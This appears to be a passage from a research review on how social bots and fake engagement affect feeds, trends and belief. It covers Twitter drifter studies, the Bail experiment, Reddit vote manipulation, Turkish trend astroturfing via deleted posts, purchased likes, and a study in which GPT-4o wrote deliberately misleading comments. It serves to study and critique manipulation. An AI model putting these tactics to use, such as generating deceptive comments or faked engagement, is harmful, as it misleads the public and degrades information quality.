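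The drifters differed only in the first account they followed. Three started with each of five news sources, which were, from left to right, *The Nation* (left), *The Washington Post* (centre-left), *USA Today*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *Breitbart News* (right). Each drifter then followed ten more accounts, five chosen at random from those its first account followed and five from that account's followers.

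Five months later, most drifters were surrounded by accounts that shared the politics of the first account they followed. Drifters that started on the right stayed there, while those that started on the left moved towards the centre. Almost 15% of the links in the *Breitbart* group's feeds led to low-credibility sources (not counting *Breitbart* itself), a higher share than in any other group.

The drifters had no political preferences, so a taste for partisan or dubious news can't explain the difference. A drifter that starts among partisans sees partisan posts, retweets some at random, and attracts followers who like them. Further follows then come largely from the same neighbourhood. Real users do have preferences, so they might end up in a narrower part of the network or might leave the neighbourhood.

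Each group had only three bots, so chance could affect where one ended up. One centre-right drifter moved left after it happened to follow CNN, and one centre-left drifter ended up among conservatives. Each political position also had only one starting account, so the 15% may reflect *Breitbart*'s followers as much as the American right. The gap in low-credibility links was still large and statistically significant. The finding that partisan drifters gained followers faster is less certain, because the test treated about 390 observations from the same three bots as independent.

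Chen and colleagues found no strong or consistent political bias when they compared what the drifters' contacts had posted with what appeared in the drifters' feeds. But Twitter's interface for researchers didn't supply the personally ranked feed that users saw, and the study couldn't assess friend recommendations. It therefore can't confirm or refute the mechanism Santos and colleagues proposed.

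The partisan drifters also followed accounts with higher bot scores than the centrist drifters did. Chen and colleagues suggest that bots may help explain the low-credibility links on the right. This is possible, but they didn't test whether those links came from bots, and the scores came from Botometer, which has the problems already described.

In *Intelligent social bots uncover the link between user preference and diversity*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe a 2018 experiment with 68 bots on the Chinese platform Weibo. Half the bots looked for entertainment news and half for news about science and technology. Each started by following two or three accounts that mostly posted on its topic. It then read the latest 50 messages, picked out those on its topic, chose a repost among them at random, and followed the account that the repost had come from. It repeated this until it followed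 100 to 120 accounts.

The two kinds of bot followed the same rule but ended up with very different feeds. For the entertainment bots, the share of messages on their topic fell from 77% at the start to 64%. For the science bots, it fell from 50% to less than 20%. Min and colleagues conclude that the variety of people's news depends more on what they like than on how they select it.

Another explanation is that Weibo had far more entertainment news than science news. If so, a bot that followed accounts at random would also have seen mostly celebrity news, and the science bots' varied feeds would partly reflect a shortage of science news. A third group of bots that followed people regardless of topic would have shown how much entertainment news an average account received.

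The science bots had more varied feeds than the entertainment bots, but their contacts were also more closely connected to one another. This is a problem for studies that treat a dense network as a sign of an echo chamber, as Chen and colleagues partly do. In a later paper, *Endogenetic structure of filter bubble in social networks* (2019), Min, Jiang and colleagues used 128 bots and again argued that a narrow feed involves more than a dense community of like-minded users.

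### Paying partisans to follow the other side

A narrow feed does not necessarily make people's opinions more extreme. *Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review of research on recommendation systems and polarisation, found that the evidence is most direct for effects on what people see and weaker for effects on their attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports that experiments with YouTube recommendations did little to polarise viewers.

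If narrow feeds cause division, showing people the other side might reduce it. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this on Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers had 1,652 of them answer ten policy questions in October 2017 and combined the answers into a score from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative).

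A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month. They told the group that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one. The bots drew their messages from 4,176 accounts of politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets, and their answers also showed whether they were reading the tweets. All participants took the policy survey again at the end.

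| Group | Shift among Republicans | Shift among Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the bot | 0.12 more conservative | 0.02 more liberal |
| People who followed it all month | 0.19 more conservative | 0.04 more liberal |
| People who answered every question correctly | 0.60 more conservative | 0.14 more liberal |

The shifts are differences from the group that got no offer. All the shifts for Republicans are statistically significant, and none for Democrats are.

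The first row is the most trustworthy because it compares everyone the researchers randomly assigned. The 0.60 is probably too high. It attributes the shift among all 316 Republicans in the treatment group to the 53 who met the definition of compliance by answering every question correctly. This assumes the bot had no effect on anyone else, including someone who read it all month and missed one question.

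The difference between how Republicans and Democrats reacted is also less certain than it looks. The result was statistically significant in one party but not in the other, which doesn't establish that the two parties differed. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference on the borderline of significance.

In Bail and colleagues' experiment, exposure to opposing views did not bring people closer to the other side, and it seems to have pushed Republicans slightly further away. But the participants were all partisans who used Twitter often, so the result may not apply to independents or occasional users. They were also paid to read messages they might otherwise have skipped. The researchers could not identify the cause of the Republicans' shift. It might have been the opposing views, seeing more political content of any kind, or a dislike of the prominent people the bot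 retweeted.

The participants also knew they were following a bot, so the experiment provides little evidence about accounts that pass for ordinary people. If people react the same way to covert bots, an operator trying to convert opponents might repel them instead, and might have more success if the aim were only to anger them.

### Bots that recommended the news

Askari, Chhabra and colleagues later tried to get people to read more news (*Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models*, 2024). They selected 28,457 American Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. For two weeks in early 2023, 28 bots replied to a randomly chosen portion of them. Each reply had a comment tailored to the user's tweet, written by the early language model GPT-2, followed by a link to a related page of a reliable and politically balanced news outlet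 and a suggestion to follow the outlet.

Users who received at least one reply followed about 0.7 more news accounts than similar users in the control group. Those who heard from bots with female names and pictures also liked slightly more news posts. No group shared more news or posted more about politics. All the effects were smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and likes increased only among people who already tweeted about politics. The finding about follows is also less certain than the size of the full sample suggests, because Twitter's interface returned complete lists of followed accounts for only 11,254 users.

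Askari and colleagues exposed users to bots far less than Bail and colleagues did, so their result doesn't show that bots have less influence than Bail and colleagues found. Someone who followed one of Bail's bots was due to receive about 720 messages in a month. The news bots sent 28,211 replies, or about one and a half for each user assigned to get them if the three experimental groups were equal in size. Users answered fewer than 1% of these replies. Askari and colleagues also didn't measure political attitudes, so the experiment can't show whether the bots made anyone more or less polarised.

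This is a more realistic test of how a bot can influence strangers, since nobody paid these users for their attention. A stronger language model than GPT-2 might have done better.

### How little false content the experiments used

None of these experiments set out to spread false content.

| Experiment | What the bots posted | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mosleh and colleagues | Retweets of prominent partisans | Follow-backs |
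| Martel and colleagues | Retweets of news outlets and prominent partisans | Follow-backs and blocks |
| Chen and colleagues | Posts and retweets chosen at random | The bots' own feeds and contacts |
| Min and colleagues | Nothing | The bots' own feeds and contacts |
| Bail and colleagues | Retweets of political accounts | Opinions on policy |
| Askari and colleagues | Comments with links to reliable news | Follows, likes and posts |

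The drifters on the right probably retweeted a few low-credibility links, and some of the politicians' tweets may have been false, but the researchers did not examine whether anybody believed a false claim. In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (2025), twelve partisan bots replied to users with corrections of misinformation. Users again preferred to follow back bots from their own party.

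The results on connections probably apply to disinformation campaigns fairly well. Users deciding whether to follow a stranger look at the profile and perhaps a few posts, and a campaign can make its bots' profiles and posts look normal. The result on opinions is harder to apply. The people in Bail's experiment read messages from politicians and organisations whose side was often obvious, whereas the source of a false story may be hidden, so people who reject an opponent's argument might still accept an invented fact.

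### Models in which a few bots sway many people

Simulations can test what would happen if bots did affect opinions. Several find that a small number of bots could have a large effect, but each result depends heavily on one assumption about people.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, start from the spiral of silence, a theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. Their silence makes their side look smaller, so more of its supporters fall silent. In an invented example, Anna hears ten people discuss a policy, five on each side, and posts only if at least 45% of the voices agree with her. When two bots join the other side, her side has five voices out of twelve, or 42%, so she stops posting. Friends who agree with her then hear one fewer voice on their side and may stop too.

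In the simulation, bots making up only 2% to 4% of a highly polarised network could be enough to determine which opinion prevailed in two out of three cases, depending on their position and how densely people were connected. This result depends on the assumption that people mistake the bots for people and judge what the majority thinks from the voices around them. Someone who also hears from colleagues, relatives and opinion polls would be harder to silence. Even where the bots succeed, people may have changed only what they say, in which case the network would look united while private opinions were as divided as before.

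In a second type of model, bots eventually bring everyone to their opinion because it never changes. Suppose that every day people move to a weighted average of what they hear, with 99% of the weight on one another and 1% on a bot. If they all start with the same opinion, the gap between them and the bot shrinks by 1% a day, so it halves in about 69 days and eventually disappears. Giving the bot less weight slows this but doesn't prevent it. The result holds only if people keep averaging forever and nothing else stops their opinions from moving.

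*Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks* (2022) uses a less extreme model in which people also receive signals from the media. Bots that mostly favour one side can still shift the whole range of opinions in their direction. This shift alone doesn't polarise people, because the distance between them can stay the same. Bots on both sides could pull people apart, but they are less effective at this in the model because they can't choose their targets by opinion. The follow-back experiments suggest that Twitter users would do some of this sorting by opinion themselves.

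Keijzer and Mäs (2021) conclude in *The strength of weak bots* that a bot may spread its views further if it posts less and has fewer contacts. In their model, each person holds several beliefs. When one person passes on a belief, the chance that the other adopts it equals the share of beliefs they already have in common.

Suppose Anna and Bruno agree on four beliefs out of five, so Bruno has an 80% chance of adopting whatever she tells him. A bot then changes Anna's mind about one of the four. They now agree on three, and she still has a 60% chance of passing the bot's belief on to him. If the bot had changed her mind about all four, they would have nothing in common and Bruno would ignore her. A very active bot can therefore convert its contacts so thoroughly that they lose their influence on everyone else. It may even lose those contacts again, because their friends never reinforce what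 the bot told them.

The result depends on the assumption that people must be similar overall to influence each other. That seems realistic for a conspiracy theory that changes someone's whole outlook, since friends may stop listening to a person who talks about nothing else. It seems less realistic for a single false story about a candidate, which Anna could pass on to Bruno while they still agree about everything else.

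Bots are more effective in the silence model when they make their side look large, but in Keijzer and Mäs's model they are more effective when they post less often. A field experiment could compare the two by randomly varying how often bots post, then surveying the bots' followers and those followers' friends. The experiment would also have to use false claims to show much about disinformation, because in all three models false beliefs spread by the same rules as true ones.

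## How automated accounts get content into ranked feeds

In the models above, bots influence people directly or through their friends. On a real platform, a bot can also reach people who don't follow it and have no friends who do, because its likes and shares can raise a post's ranking.

The platform shows a new post to some users and records their reactions. Likes and shares raise the platform's estimate of how interested other people will be, so it shows the post more widely. Some of the new viewers like or share it too, which raises the estimate again. Bots can supply the early likes that start this loop.

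How far the loop goes depends mostly on the post. Suppose, as an invented example, that every like brings a post 30 more views and that 2% of viewers like it. A hundred fake likes bring 3,000 views, which bring 60 real likes, which bring 1,800 more views. The spread dies out after about 7,500 views. If 4% of viewers like the post, each round brings more views than the last, and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of people who might be interested. But a post that appealing might well have taken off from its first few real likes, in which case the bots only made it spread sooner.

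The example assumes that the platform counts a fake like as a real one. Platforms try to avoid this, and a ranking system that relies mainly on each user's own history, as X's 2026 model does, gives strangers' likes less influence. A visible like count could also change how people react to a post once they see it, even if the likes don't affect its ranking.

### What one false vote does

Two field experiments measured the effect of adding a single vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran one on an unnamed news site where users vote comments up or down, which MIT News described as similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or no added vote.

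The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. Upvoted comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

Downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed the false downvote while others corrected it, and that the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, a Microsoft researcher who was not involved, suggested to MIT News that the correction might reflect a friendly voting habit on that site.

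The site listed comments by how recent they were, so an extra vote didn't move a comment up the page. The experiment therefore measures only people's reaction to the score, and ranking by votes would add a further effect.

Votes affect the order of posts and comments on Reddit. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program on the site from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes it picked the newest post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. The two programs covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

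| What received the vote | Effect of one upvote on the average final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear effect | −37% |

The result for Reddit posts is the most relevant to ranked feeds. An upvoted post was also about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, which would make it one of the most popular on the site. Glenski and Weninger are confident that the upvote worked mainly by making posts more visible. They are probably right, but they didn't record how many people saw each post, and Reddit users could also see the score, which may have influenced their votes.

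The 11% is an average, and most posts gained much less. At least half of posts finished with a score of 2 or less, while a few reached the thousands and pulled the average up. A false vote usually does nothing, but occasionally it helps a post that people turn out to like. A vote that came an hour late helped a post about as much as an immediate one, so timing may matter less than the loop suggests.

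The Reddit comment results are less reliable. The program was meant to assign an upvote, a downvote or no vote with equal probability, but the three groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce differences that large. Either comments must have dropped out of some groups more than others, or the program must not have assigned votes as intended, and either problem could have distorted the averages. The three groups of posts are about as equal in size as random assignment would make them.

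Neither experiment tested what happens when bots add hundreds of votes. That many votes could have a much larger effect, or the platform could notice and cancel them all. The researchers also voted on whatever people posted, so the results don't show whether false stories benefit more than true ones.

### Faked trends on Twitter

Twitter's list of trends showed words and hashtags that users had suddenly started posting. By default, Twitter tailored the list to each user's location and the accounts they followed, but it also had lists for particular places, such as Turkey, that were the same for everyone who viewed them. A slogan near the top of a national list could reach people who followed none of the accounts posting it.

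In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues found that Twitter's list of trends had been open to large-scale faking in Turkey since June 2015. Hundreds of accounts would post the same keyword, surrounded by random dictionary words, at almost the same moment and then delete the posts within minutes. The keyword still trended because Twitter's software ignored deletions. The posts were usually gone by the time users clicked on the trend.

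The researchers found the deleted posts in an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They labelled several thousand trends by hand, then used a simple rule to find the rest. When tested on trends that weren't used to develop it, the rule caught about 99% of the faked ones and raised no false alarms. It is far more accurate than Botometer because it only has to detect one peculiar pattern, not bots in general.

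Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule identified 32,895 attacked trends, counting a keyword once for each day it trended. They involved 19,485 different keywords and 108,682 accounts. Many of these accounts belonged to real people. In a sample of 1,031 that were still active, nearly half had original posts and conversations, and Elmas and colleagues suspect that attackers had hijacked most of those. They interviewed 13 of the owners, who either hadn't known about the hijacking or hadn't thought it worth fixing.

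The attacks almost certainly caused the trends. Elmas and colleagues had exact times for the summer of 2019, and in 71% of cases the attackers had deleted all their posts before the keyword reached the trending list. In about 90% of cases, deleted posts made up at least half of the activity before the keyword trended. They estimate that 95% of attacks succeeded, although they would have missed small attacks, which probably failed more often.

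During that summer, attacked keywords made up an average of 47.5% of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five each day, and 26.7% of those that reached the top ten. They also made up about 20% of the keywords in the worldwide top ten. They stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for other top-ten trends.

Rank and time on the list are as close as the study gets to exposure. Turkey had 11.8 million active Twitter users, but outsiders don't know how many looked at the list, let alone how many noticed a particular slogan. Three cases in the study suggest that the public's response varied a great deal:

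- A hashtag advertising a café drew no posts from anyone except the attackers.
- Popular users took up a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election, and it spread widely.
- A hashtag demanding that Syrians leave the country caused a national controversy in 2018. Academic studies later treated it as a spontaneous outburst by the public.

The last case raises the most concern about disinformation. The hashtag's place on the list gave a false impression of what Turks were talking about, even though the hashtag itself contained no claim a fact-checker could rate. Real users then discussed it, which made that impression partly true.

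Most of the faked trends were not about politics. Of the 6,566 keywords that trended through attacks in 2019, about a third were illicit advertisements, mainly for betting sites, and 12% were slogans for or against a party or politician. Many others were appeals to the government for jobs or pardons. The same groups of accounts promoted rival parties, which suggests that the attackers sold trends to anyone who paid.

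Elmas and colleagues reported the problem to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes the same accounts taking part in attack after attack. Twitter may have recognised some of the fake activity. Its count of posts per trend was lower for attacked trends than for others (a median of 18,000 against 27,000), although the archive contained more undeleted posts about the attacked ones. If Twitter did recognise the activity, it discounted suspicious posts when it counted a trend's size but not when it decided what was trending.

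### Buying likes to see what survives

NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, has tested platforms since 2019 by buying fake engagement from commercial sellers and checking how much of it the platforms remove. In the 2019 round, it bought more than 54,000 interactions with little or no resistance.

The latest round took place between September and November 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and paid ten sellers to promote them. The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The researchers traced this activity to 30,011 fake accounts. They report a cost of €252, but give the same figure for a separate test of advertisements, so one of the two may be a mistake.

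They counted the remaining engagement after four weeks and the remaining accounts after five.

| Platform | Fake engagement still there | Fake accounts still there |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 100% | 45% |
| Instagram | 84% | 78% |
| Facebook | 79% | 61% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 4% |
| TikTok | 68% or 83% | 96% |
| YouTube | 56% | 45% |
| X | 43% | 18% |

The report gives two different figures for engagement on TikTok. Even with the higher one, every platform with a comparable figure from the 2024 round removed more this time. In 2020, more than 90% of the engagement remained on every platform except X, where 74% did.

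VKontakte, a Russian network, shows why the two columns differ. It removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. People running a campaign only to get high numbers on a post may not care if the accounts are later removed.

How quickly the engagement arrives is more relevant to ranking than the four-week figures, because a news post has usually had most of its audience long before four weeks. On average, about 76% of the engagement ordered arrived within three days, down from 96% in 2024. This could mean that platforms are blocking more of it, or that sellers are delivering it more slowly to avoid detection.

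It is also unclear whether any of the fake likes affected what real people saw. A platform can keep displaying a like but ignore it in the ranking, without the buyer or seller knowing. The purchased views don't settle this, because a post's view counter can rise by a thousand without anyone seeing the post. The report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues doesn't compare the promoted posts with similar unpromoted ones, which could have shown whether the promoted posts drew extra reactions from genuine users. The test is good evidence that fake likes and views are cheap and often last, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they increase a post's reach.

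Advertising may be a more dependable way into people's feeds. In the separate test, the researchers ran ads mostly from fake accounts they had bought ready-made, and paid €130 for 206,234 views, or about 63 cents per thousand. The platforms' own systems distributed the ads, so a good share of the viewers were presumably real, but the ads drew only 200 likes, about one per thousand views.

The other content the purchased accounts promoted was mostly cryptocurrency scams and commercial advertising. Some was political, including praise for China's armed forces on four platforms. The researchers couldn't tell who had ordered it, and promoting a video of a missile parade isn't necessarily disinformation.

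### How bots could lower the quality of feeds

Since nobody outside the platforms can observe the whole process, researchers also simulate it. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong et al., 2019) models a network in which each user has a short feed of posts from the accounts they follow. At every step, a user writes a new post or reshares one from their feed. That post then enters the feeds of the user's followers, where it replaces an older one.

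Each post has a quality, such as how accurate it is, and an appeal, which determines how likely people are to reshare it. The two can differ, so a false post can be more tempting than a true one. Bots post only low-quality content, and the model varies three things about them:

- Infiltration is how likely ordinary users are to follow the bots.
- Flooding is how much the bots post.
- Deception is how likely their posts are to be extremely appealing despite their low quality.

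Suppose Anna follows ten accounts that post equally often, and one of them is a bot that posts only junk. A tenth of the posts entering her feed are junk. If the bot posts five times as often as each of the others, it supplies 5 posts out of every 14, or 36%. If its posts are also unusually appealing, Anna shares some of them with friends who don't follow the bot, and the junk displaces better posts in their feeds too.

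Truong and colleagues find that infiltration does the most damage, and that flooding and deception make it worse. This makes sense because, in the model, a bot with no followers affects no one, however much it posts. They also find that bots do less harm when they concentrate on particular targets, such as influential users, than when they look for followers more broadly. If that holds in reality, mentioning celebrities may have been a poor strategy for the bots that did so in 2016.

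The model assumes users can't judge quality and respond only to appeal and similar signals. Real users sometimes recognise nonsense, and some unfollow an account that posts too much. The early field experiments support the idea that people will follow bots, but those bots approached at most a few thousand people each time. A large campaign might have a lower success rate. The result is about what appears in feeds, so a drop in average quality doesn't mean anyone believed the worse posts.

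### How a bot could mislead the recommender

A bot might also affect people by changing what the recommendation software learns about them. Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human‑bot interaction*, tested this in a simulation with 100 users and one bot. Opinions ran from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant unsure and either end meant certain. The users started scattered around 0.5, and the bot stayed at 0.8.

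Each round has three steps:

1. The software shows each user an opinion that someone else has expressed, choosing one that it predicts the user will engage with.
2. The user decides whether to engage. People in the model prefer opinions that are close to their own, and they also prefer opinions that are extreme.
3. A user who engages moves to a new opinion. The software adds the user's decision to its records and learns from it.

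The software predicts engagement only from how far apart two opinions are. For the first ten rounds it picks at random to gather data.

The rule for changing an opinion comes from Bayes' theorem. If T is the user's opinion and E is the opinion the user sees, then:

O = 0.5 + 0.2 × (E − 0.5)

new opinion = T × O / (T × O + (1 − T) × (1 − O))

The first line gives less weight to what others say, since users only partly trust them. If Anna is at 0.6 and engages with the bot at 0.8, O is 0.56 and she moves to about 0.66. If she instead engages with Bruno, who is also at 0.6, she moves to about 0.62. She becomes more certain even though Bruno was no more certain than she was, because his agreement counts as new evidence under the rule.

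Pescetelli and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with the bot and 100 times without it, using the same random starting points. The bot moved the average opinion by more than ten percentage points, and nearly every user shifted by between 11 and 15 points. With the bot, the software also estimated that people were less put off by opinions far from their own (a coefficient of −4.08, compared with −4.86 without the bot), so it became more likely to recommend distant views.

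The researchers argue that the bot's influence was mostly indirect, since only about 2% of users engaged with it in any one round. But in a population of 100, that adds up to about 180 encounters over the 90 rounds after the random phase, enough for the bot to have reached nearly everybody directly. Those users then influenced one another. The software's estimate did change within the model, but the simulation doesn't show how much of the shift in opinion that change caused. A version in which the software learned from the bot's activity but never showed anyone the bot's posts would have separated this effect from that of direct exposure.

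The starting point also favours the bot. Users begin evenly balanced, and agreement makes them more certain, so the group tends to drift towards one end or the other, going to 0 in some runs and 1 in others. A small push can decide the direction of such a finely balanced group, but it would probably matter less among people who already held firm views. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one network size and structure and that real recommendation systems are far more complex.

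### Simulated users run by a language model

Newer simulations replace some of these formulas with a language model. *Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates six communities on subjects such as politics and sport, each with about 100 users based on real X accounts. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to estimate from the accounts' posts how resistant each user was to false claims. They then added bots, with 15% of each community spreading a false story and 5% correcting it.

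The stories came from fact-checking sites. In most communities, the share of users who believed and spread a story peaked after about 24 of the 72 time steps. Stories took 60 to 72 steps to cross the whole network because communities had few links between them. More users shared corrections than shared the false stories as true.

Corrections with facts and figures worked best when the bots began early, and they did better than personal stories in politics, business and technology. Corrections that began in the middle or late stages did little and sometimes backfired in politics.

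The simulation can't show how much the malicious bots contributed, because Qiao and colleagues never varied the number of these bots or removed them. The assumed 15% is also generous. It is close to Bessi and Ferrara's estimate for the 2016 election debate, which depended on bot scores that nobody had checked by hand.

A language model makes the simulated users' reactions more varied, but not more accurate unless its output matches how people react. The researchers checked that the network and the general course of a rumour looked realistic, but many inaccurate simulations could also pass that check. Some of the results were also built in, because one formula lowers a user's resistance each time they see disinformation and raises it after a correction. The simulation therefore assumes that repeated exposure works and can't be evidence for it.

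### The views that only platforms can count

None of this research measures how many times real people saw a post because of bots. Platforms could estimate this with an experiment, as Twitter could have done with the stories of 2016. They would ignore likes and shares from suspected bots when ranking a random half of new posts, then compare how many views each half got from real users. They could also recalculate old rankings without those likes and shares, but this would not account for any reactions from real users that the extra views led to.

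Such an estimate would still depend on finding the bots. In the StratCom test, 96% of the accounts purchased on TikTok were still there after five weeks. If TikTok had failed to recognise them, it would have counted their likes and views as human and underestimated the effect of bots.

The data platforms publish is much less useful. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Meta reports how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but not from Instagram; YouTube and Bluesky give partial annual figures; and X's latest report covers 2024. TikTok publishes the most, including details of covert influence campaigns. But a count of removed accounts doesn't show whether they had got content into anyone's feed first. A platform could delete a million accounts within minutes of their creation, before they had any effect, and miss a few hundred that pushed a false story into thousands of feeds.

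## Whether fake popularity and bot comments make people believe false news

Even if a platform ignores fake likes when it ranks posts, people who see a high count may take it as a sign that a false story is true. They may also share the story without believing it, and in two of the most relevant experiments on like counts, participants answered questions only about sharing.

### Like counts and sharing

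Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, used an online game called Fakey. The game shows players a mock feed of ten real articles at a time, five from mainstream outlets and five from low-credibility sources. Each article displays a single combined count of likes and shares, which the game picks at random, up to a million. Players can share, like, fact-check or skip each article. They earn points for sharing or liking mainstream articles and for fact-checking low-credibility ones.

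About 8,600 people played the game over 19 months in 2018 and 2019 and saw roughly 120,000 articles. The higher the number, the more often players liked or shared low-credibility articles and the less often they fact-checked them. Since the game assigned the numbers at random, they very likely caused the difference.

Avram and colleagues describe the correlations as near-perfect (0.97 for liking and sharing, −0.97 for fact-checking), but these figures don't measure how large the effect was. The researchers sorted articles into a few groups by how high the engagement number was, then correlated the groups' average rates with it. If the sharing rates in three successive groups had been 10.0%, 10.1% and 10.2%, the correlation would still have been 1. High numbers also made players like and share mainstream articles more, though less consistently (0.66).

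Nobody asked the players whether they believed the articles. Their use of the fact-check button comes closest to measuring belief, because the instructions described it as a way to signal distrust.

Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, ran a similar test on a mock feed with no fact-check button and no points. The 628 American participants each scrolled through 120 posts, including 90 news items from a set that was half true and half false. Some participants, chosen at random, saw random numbers of likes and shares on every post, while the others saw no numbers.

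Among participants who saw how many times an item had been shared, higher counts led to more sharing, by about the same amount for true and false news. The published estimates imply that participants would share a false item 4.1% of the time if it had no previous shares and about 6% of the time if it had ten. For a true item, the rate would rise from 6.5% to about 9%.

The comparison with the group that saw no numbers gave a more surprising result. The approximate rates below also follow from the published estimates.

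| Group | Shared false news | Shared true news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counts shown | 5.4% | 6.4% | 1.0 points |
| Counts shown | 4.8% | 7.4% | 2.6 points |

So showing counts shifted the balance of sharing towards true news, even though high counts made people share false items more. Fakey could not have detected this because every article in the game had a count, so its data only compare high counts with low ones. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw counts shared false items with low counts less often than the other group shared false items with no count. They shared false items more often than that group only when the count was above about four.

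It isn't clear why the counts helped. They were random, so nobody could have used them to spot a false story. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the counts may have made people pay more attention, but they didn't test this.

This finding matters to a platform deciding whether to display counts. It is less relevant to bots, because an operator can raise the count on a story but can't control whether the platform shows it. In both experiments, a higher count got a false story more shares.

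Neither study gives a good estimate of how many more. Fakey's players were looking for dubious articles, and Epstein and colleagues think this constant reminder about accuracy changed the players' behavior. Participants in Epstein and colleagues' own experiment only said what they would consider sharing. The posts in their feed also had low counts, typically around 20 likes and one or two shares, so the experiment can't show what effect 20,000 purchased likes would have.

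### Like counts and belief

Luo, Hancock and Markowitz (2020), in *Credibility Perceptions and Detection Accuracy of Fake News Headlines on Social Media*, used two online experiments to measure whether people believed news headlines. Participants judged the headlines correctly about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. In the second experiment, a high number of Facebook likes made headlines more credible, which improved people's accuracy on real news and reduced it on fake news.

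Likes could make more people believe false posts without making anyone worse at telling true from false. In Tang and Millet (2026), *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions*, participants correctly identified 77% of real posts and 57% of fake ones, which means they judged 43% of the fakes to be real. Their truth discernment was the difference between 77% and 43%, or 34 points. If extra likes raised both of those figures by five points, discernment would still be 34 points, but more people would believe the fakes.

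In a smaller experiment with similar results, Wang and Lu (2022) showed 267 Twitter users a false conspiracy theory about COVID-19. The users found it more credible when the post displayed high engagement counts than when it displayed none, and when a close contact rather than a celebrity had retweeted it. Bots can easily supply high counts, but it is much harder for them to pose as someone's close friend.

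The largest of these experiments found that engagement counts had no significant effect on how accurate people rated political headlines or how likely they said they would be to share them. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate 21 headlines each. Each headline was randomly assigned a low, medium or high engagement count, or none. With about 21,000 ratings, the study should have picked up any sizeable average effect.

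This result is not conclusive. Three of the four groups also saw a credibility rating from ChatGPT or a label describing media bias, which may have drawn attention away from the likes. Hoq and colleagues add that counts may look arbitrary outside a familiar platform. They also sorted the headlines by political leaning rather than by truth, so the result could hide an effect limited to false headlines.

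Many likes may even make some readers suspicious. In the second of two experiments in Molina, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Reading, Commenting and Sharing of Fake News*, high like counts made people uneasy, and this unease encouraged them to comment on false stories. The study measured engagement rather than belief, but even sceptical comments may help a false story spread in feeds that promote posts with more engagement.

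Fake likes probably make a doubtful headline slightly more believable in some settings. The evidence that they increase sharing is stronger, but it still comes from mock social media feeds.

### Comments written to mislead

Comments, unlike likes, can give people reasons to believe a claim. In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) tested whether comments written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o could mislead people about the news. They measured people's belief in the news and their willingness to share it.

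The 176 participants, recruited in the United States, each reviewed about ten political stories on a website that resembled a forum. The stories came from a pool of 17 real stories and 13 that contained false information. After reading a story and the comments below it, participants judged the story real or fake and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to share it. They could earn a small bonus for correct judgments. The instructions described the other commenters as fellow participants.

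The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- The control group saw three comments that people had written in a pilot study.
- The second group saw three human comments and three from GPT-4o.
- The third group saw three human comments, each with a reply from GPT-4o.

The bots always argued against the truth. If a story was real they called it fake, and if it was fake they defended it.

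The table shows how far each bot group fell below the control group. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Measure | Bot comments | Bot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of real-or-fake judgments | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Truth discernment | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Willingness to share real news | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Willingness to share fake news | No significant change | No significant change |

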